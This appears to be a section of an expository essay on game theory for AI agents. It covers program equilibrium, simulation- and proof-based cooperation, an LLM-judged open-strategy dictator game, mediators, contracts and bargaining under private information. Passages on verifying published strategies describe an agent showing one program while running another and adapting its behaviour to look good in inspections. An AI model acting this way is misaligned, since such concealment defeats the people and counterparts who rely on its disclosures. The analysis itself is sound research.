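
Agents might not need promises or rulings if they could read each other's strategies. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines players who each submit a computer program to play for them. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

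In a single period of the base game, a player could submit a program that is peaceful if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. Two copies of this program are peaceful and get 1 each. If one player submits anything else, the program attacks, and that player gets at most 0.3. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium even if the two players never meet again, because the response comes at the same moment as the harm.

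Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least the worst payoff the others can force on it. This is the folk theorem without repetition, and like that theorem, it allows too many outcomes. Tennenholtz's result also assumes an agreed programming language and a shared machine that shows each program the other's real text.

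Comparing texts is a very fragile test. If one company's version contains an extra space, the two programs attack each other even though they would behave identically. Two developers would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and if they could do that, they could have agreed on much else.

A sturdier program attacks unless it can prove that the other will be peaceful. When two such programs meet, the reasoning looks circular, because each is peaceful only if it can prove that the other will be. Löb's theorem resolves this. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the statement is provable. Here, a proof that both programs are peaceful would make both peaceful, so the proof exists, and both programs can find it if they search long enough. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out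 that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

Running the other program is easier than proving things about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that, with a small probability ε, is peaceful without simulating the other program, and otherwise simulates it and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program is peaceful without simulating. With ε at 5 percent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program is peaceful, the program that simulated it copies it, and so on up to the real agents.

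An agent that always attacks the copying program in the base game gets about 0.55, less than the 1 from peace. But an agent that attacks at random 30 percent of the time gets about 1.12, because a lone strike raises the pair's joint payoff and the copying program often fails to strike back at the right moment. The proof-seeking program doesn't have this weakness, since nobody can prove that a random attacker will be peaceful.

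Developers may not need to choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) shows that the simulating program and a proof-seeking one also cooperate with each other in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

In larger groups, it again becomes hard to tell an attack from a punishment. Suppose A simulates B and sees it attack. B may be punishing C for an attack it saw in its own simulation, so A can't tell which of them to punish. If A simulates everyone, each simulated program starts several more simulations, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs one shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Without such a sequence, simulation can't support all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

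Agents may also see only part of each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports prisoner's dilemma experiments in which more transparency supported more cooperation, although the list of possible programs was common knowledge.

### Two norms that punish each other

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short texts in plain English. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. Before each decision, an LLM reads both players' strategies and works out what the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles the second time. Players value additional units less the more they have, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

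Of the nine strategies, always taking came last and always sharing came second to last. The most successful was Mirror, which shares with exactly those recipients that would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, their texts are consistent with either both sharing or both taking. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the games, chose sharing, so its own inclination determined the equilibrium.

The next two strategies share with cooperators and take from those who take from everyone. They differ in how they treat players that share with everyone, including takers. *Cooperation Coalition* takes from these generous players, on the grounds that they make taking profitable. *Chivalry* protects them by treating each recipient as that recipient would treat a player who always shares. The two strategies therefore take from each other, Chivalry because Cooperation Coalition exploits generous players, and Cooperation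 Coalition because Chivalry supports them by sharing.

Their feud reduces the pair's joint payoff by about 40 percent compared with sharing, but which of them wins has little effect on average welfare. Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies became more common, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. With strong selection, Cooperation Coalition survived and generous players went extinct in about 80 percent of the populations. In the other 20 percent, both Chivalry and the generous players survived. Average welfare differed by 0.3 percent between the two outcomes.

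Readable strategies let everyone in this game know everyone else's rule, but they don't ensure agreement on it. Being able to read a rule also doesn't fully settle what it means. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings, they agreed with the original judge in 97.5 and 96.3 percent of cases, respectively. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as supporting takers. The results also depend on the nine strategies used, since a different pool could favour others.

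### Is the published strategy the one in use?

In all these models, each agent runs the same program that others read. An agent that could show a peaceful program and run a different one would get 5.3 instead of 1 in a single period of the base game. If nothing prevented this, every agent would do it and nobody would trust a published strategy.

Suppose that inspectors sometimes detect the switch before play begins, and that the other agent then attacks too. Honest disclosure is then worthwhile only if inspectors catch at least 86 percent of false disclosures. An agent reading published programs does better to trust them than to attack everyone as long as no more than about 19 percent are false.

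Checking an AI agent is harder than comparing two files. Hardware may be able to certify which model is running, but the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and later messages. Glass notes that in practice one would have to investigate the agent's behaviour and inner workings, and that the agent may be adapting its behaviour to look good in those tests. Shi and colleagues could compare plans with announcements only because they had access to both. Disclosure can also endanger an honest agent, because an attacker could use a full description of its defences.

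### Mediators and contracts

A *mediator* is a third party that acts for any agent that chooses to hand over its decision. Suppose the mediator keeps the peace if both agents hand over, and attacks on behalf of an agent that hands over alone. In a single period of the base game, an agent that hands over gets 1 if the other does the same. If the other attacks on its own instead, the agent gets 0.3, the same as if it had attacked too. Handing over is therefore never worse than attacking, however likely the other is to attack. When agents choose for themselves, the fear of being attacked while keeping the peace undermines peace. The mediator removes that fear because it knows whether both agents have handed over before it acts.

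The agents must know the mediator's rule and believe the mediator will follow it. They must also be unable to bypass the mediator and strike on their own, and the mediator must know which acts count as strikes. A mediator secretly working for the other side will keep an agent peaceful while its opponent attacks. If the other agent is certain to hand its decisions to the mediator, an agent should do the same only if it thinks the chance that the mediator will betray it is about 19 percent or less.

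Contracts change the agents' payoffs but leave the choice of action to them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each side promises to honour the contract on condition that the other promises the same. This resembles the programs described above, except that a court or other enforcer takes the place of the shared machine.

Even a small payment can make a large difference. Suppose that in the repeated base game, an agent that strikes a peaceful one must pay its victim an amount t. The payoff from a surprise attack falls to 8 − t, and the victim's payoff rises from 0 to t. Peace then passes the test for strategic risk if

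2 + t > 3 − t,

which means that t must be more than 0.5. The payment lowers the temptation to strike and the fear of being struck by the same amount. If the enforcer can identify the striker and collect only half of the time, the payment has to be more than 1.

A contract needs both sides to accept the same evidence and the same description of the offence, so the dispute over idle time could become a dispute over the contract's wording. There must also be something to collect a penalty from, so a short-lived agent may have to pay a deposit in advance.

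Mediators and contracts worked best in CoopEval, but the agents there could assume that the experimenters' software would work as described. Agents from rival companies would first have to find a third party they both trusted.

### Would more capable agents manage without help?

One view is that these difficulties will fade as agents become more capable. War is wasteful, so many agreements would leave both sides better off, and capable agents should be able to find one. They could also form an alliance, or jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. They might be better than people at checking each other's programs, and quicker to see that a quarrel like the one between Chivalry and Cooperation Coalition isn't worth having. Glass suggests that whether two such strategies cooperate depends on how far ahead their authors thought.

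Private information is one reason for doubt. Suppose A and B are bargaining over 10 units of computing power, and a fight would destroy 2 of them and leave the winner with the remaining 8. If B is strong, it wins 60 percent of the time and expects 4.8 from fighting. If it is weak, it wins 20 percent of the time and expects 1.6. Only B knows which it is. A can offer 4.8, which B will accept in either case, or 1.6, which B will accept only if it is weak. The low offer is better for A if it thinks B is weak with probability above about 38 percent, but it leads to a fight if B is strong.

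A makes no mistake in this example, so better reasoning wouldn't change its offer. Proof of B's strength would help, but B can't prove its strength just by claiming it, because a weak B would say the same. More capable agents may be better at producing proof, but they may also be better at faking it, and it's hard to say which ability will grow faster.

Agents can also fight when they know everything about each other, if one of them can't commit to keeping the peace. Suppose both know that from the next period on, a first strike by B will be worth 11 to it instead of 8. Peace is worth only 10, so B will then attack. A expects 3.7 if it waits for this and 8 if it strikes a peaceful B now, so it strikes. B foresees that, so both attack immediately and each gets 3. B would be willing to promise never to use its new advantage, but it would gain by breaking that promise once it had the advantage.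 A contract or a verified program could bind it. The optimistic view therefore seems to depend on capable agents being able to build such devices and trust them.

The ability to commit can also cause conflict. In the dispute over idle time, insisting on its own rule helps an owner only if the other side is flexible, so each owner has a reason to commit its agent first, without waiting to learn what the other has done. If both do this, their agents go to war, and faster agents could do so sooner. An agent could instead commit to insist only if the other hasn't already committed to insisting, but that gives the other a reason to commit quickly.

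More reasoning can even increase the fear of attack, as it does in the electronic mail game. The unravelling in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race requires a similar chain of reasoning.

Capability is most likely to help where agents share a goal but have trouble coordinating, as in CooperBench. It helps less where an agent gains by hiding its strength or committing first. In those cases, much depends on whether agents can verify each other's strength and commitments before either has a reason to strike. The arguments on both sides are still theoretical, because experiments so far have tested agents that struggle to coordinate even when they share a goal.
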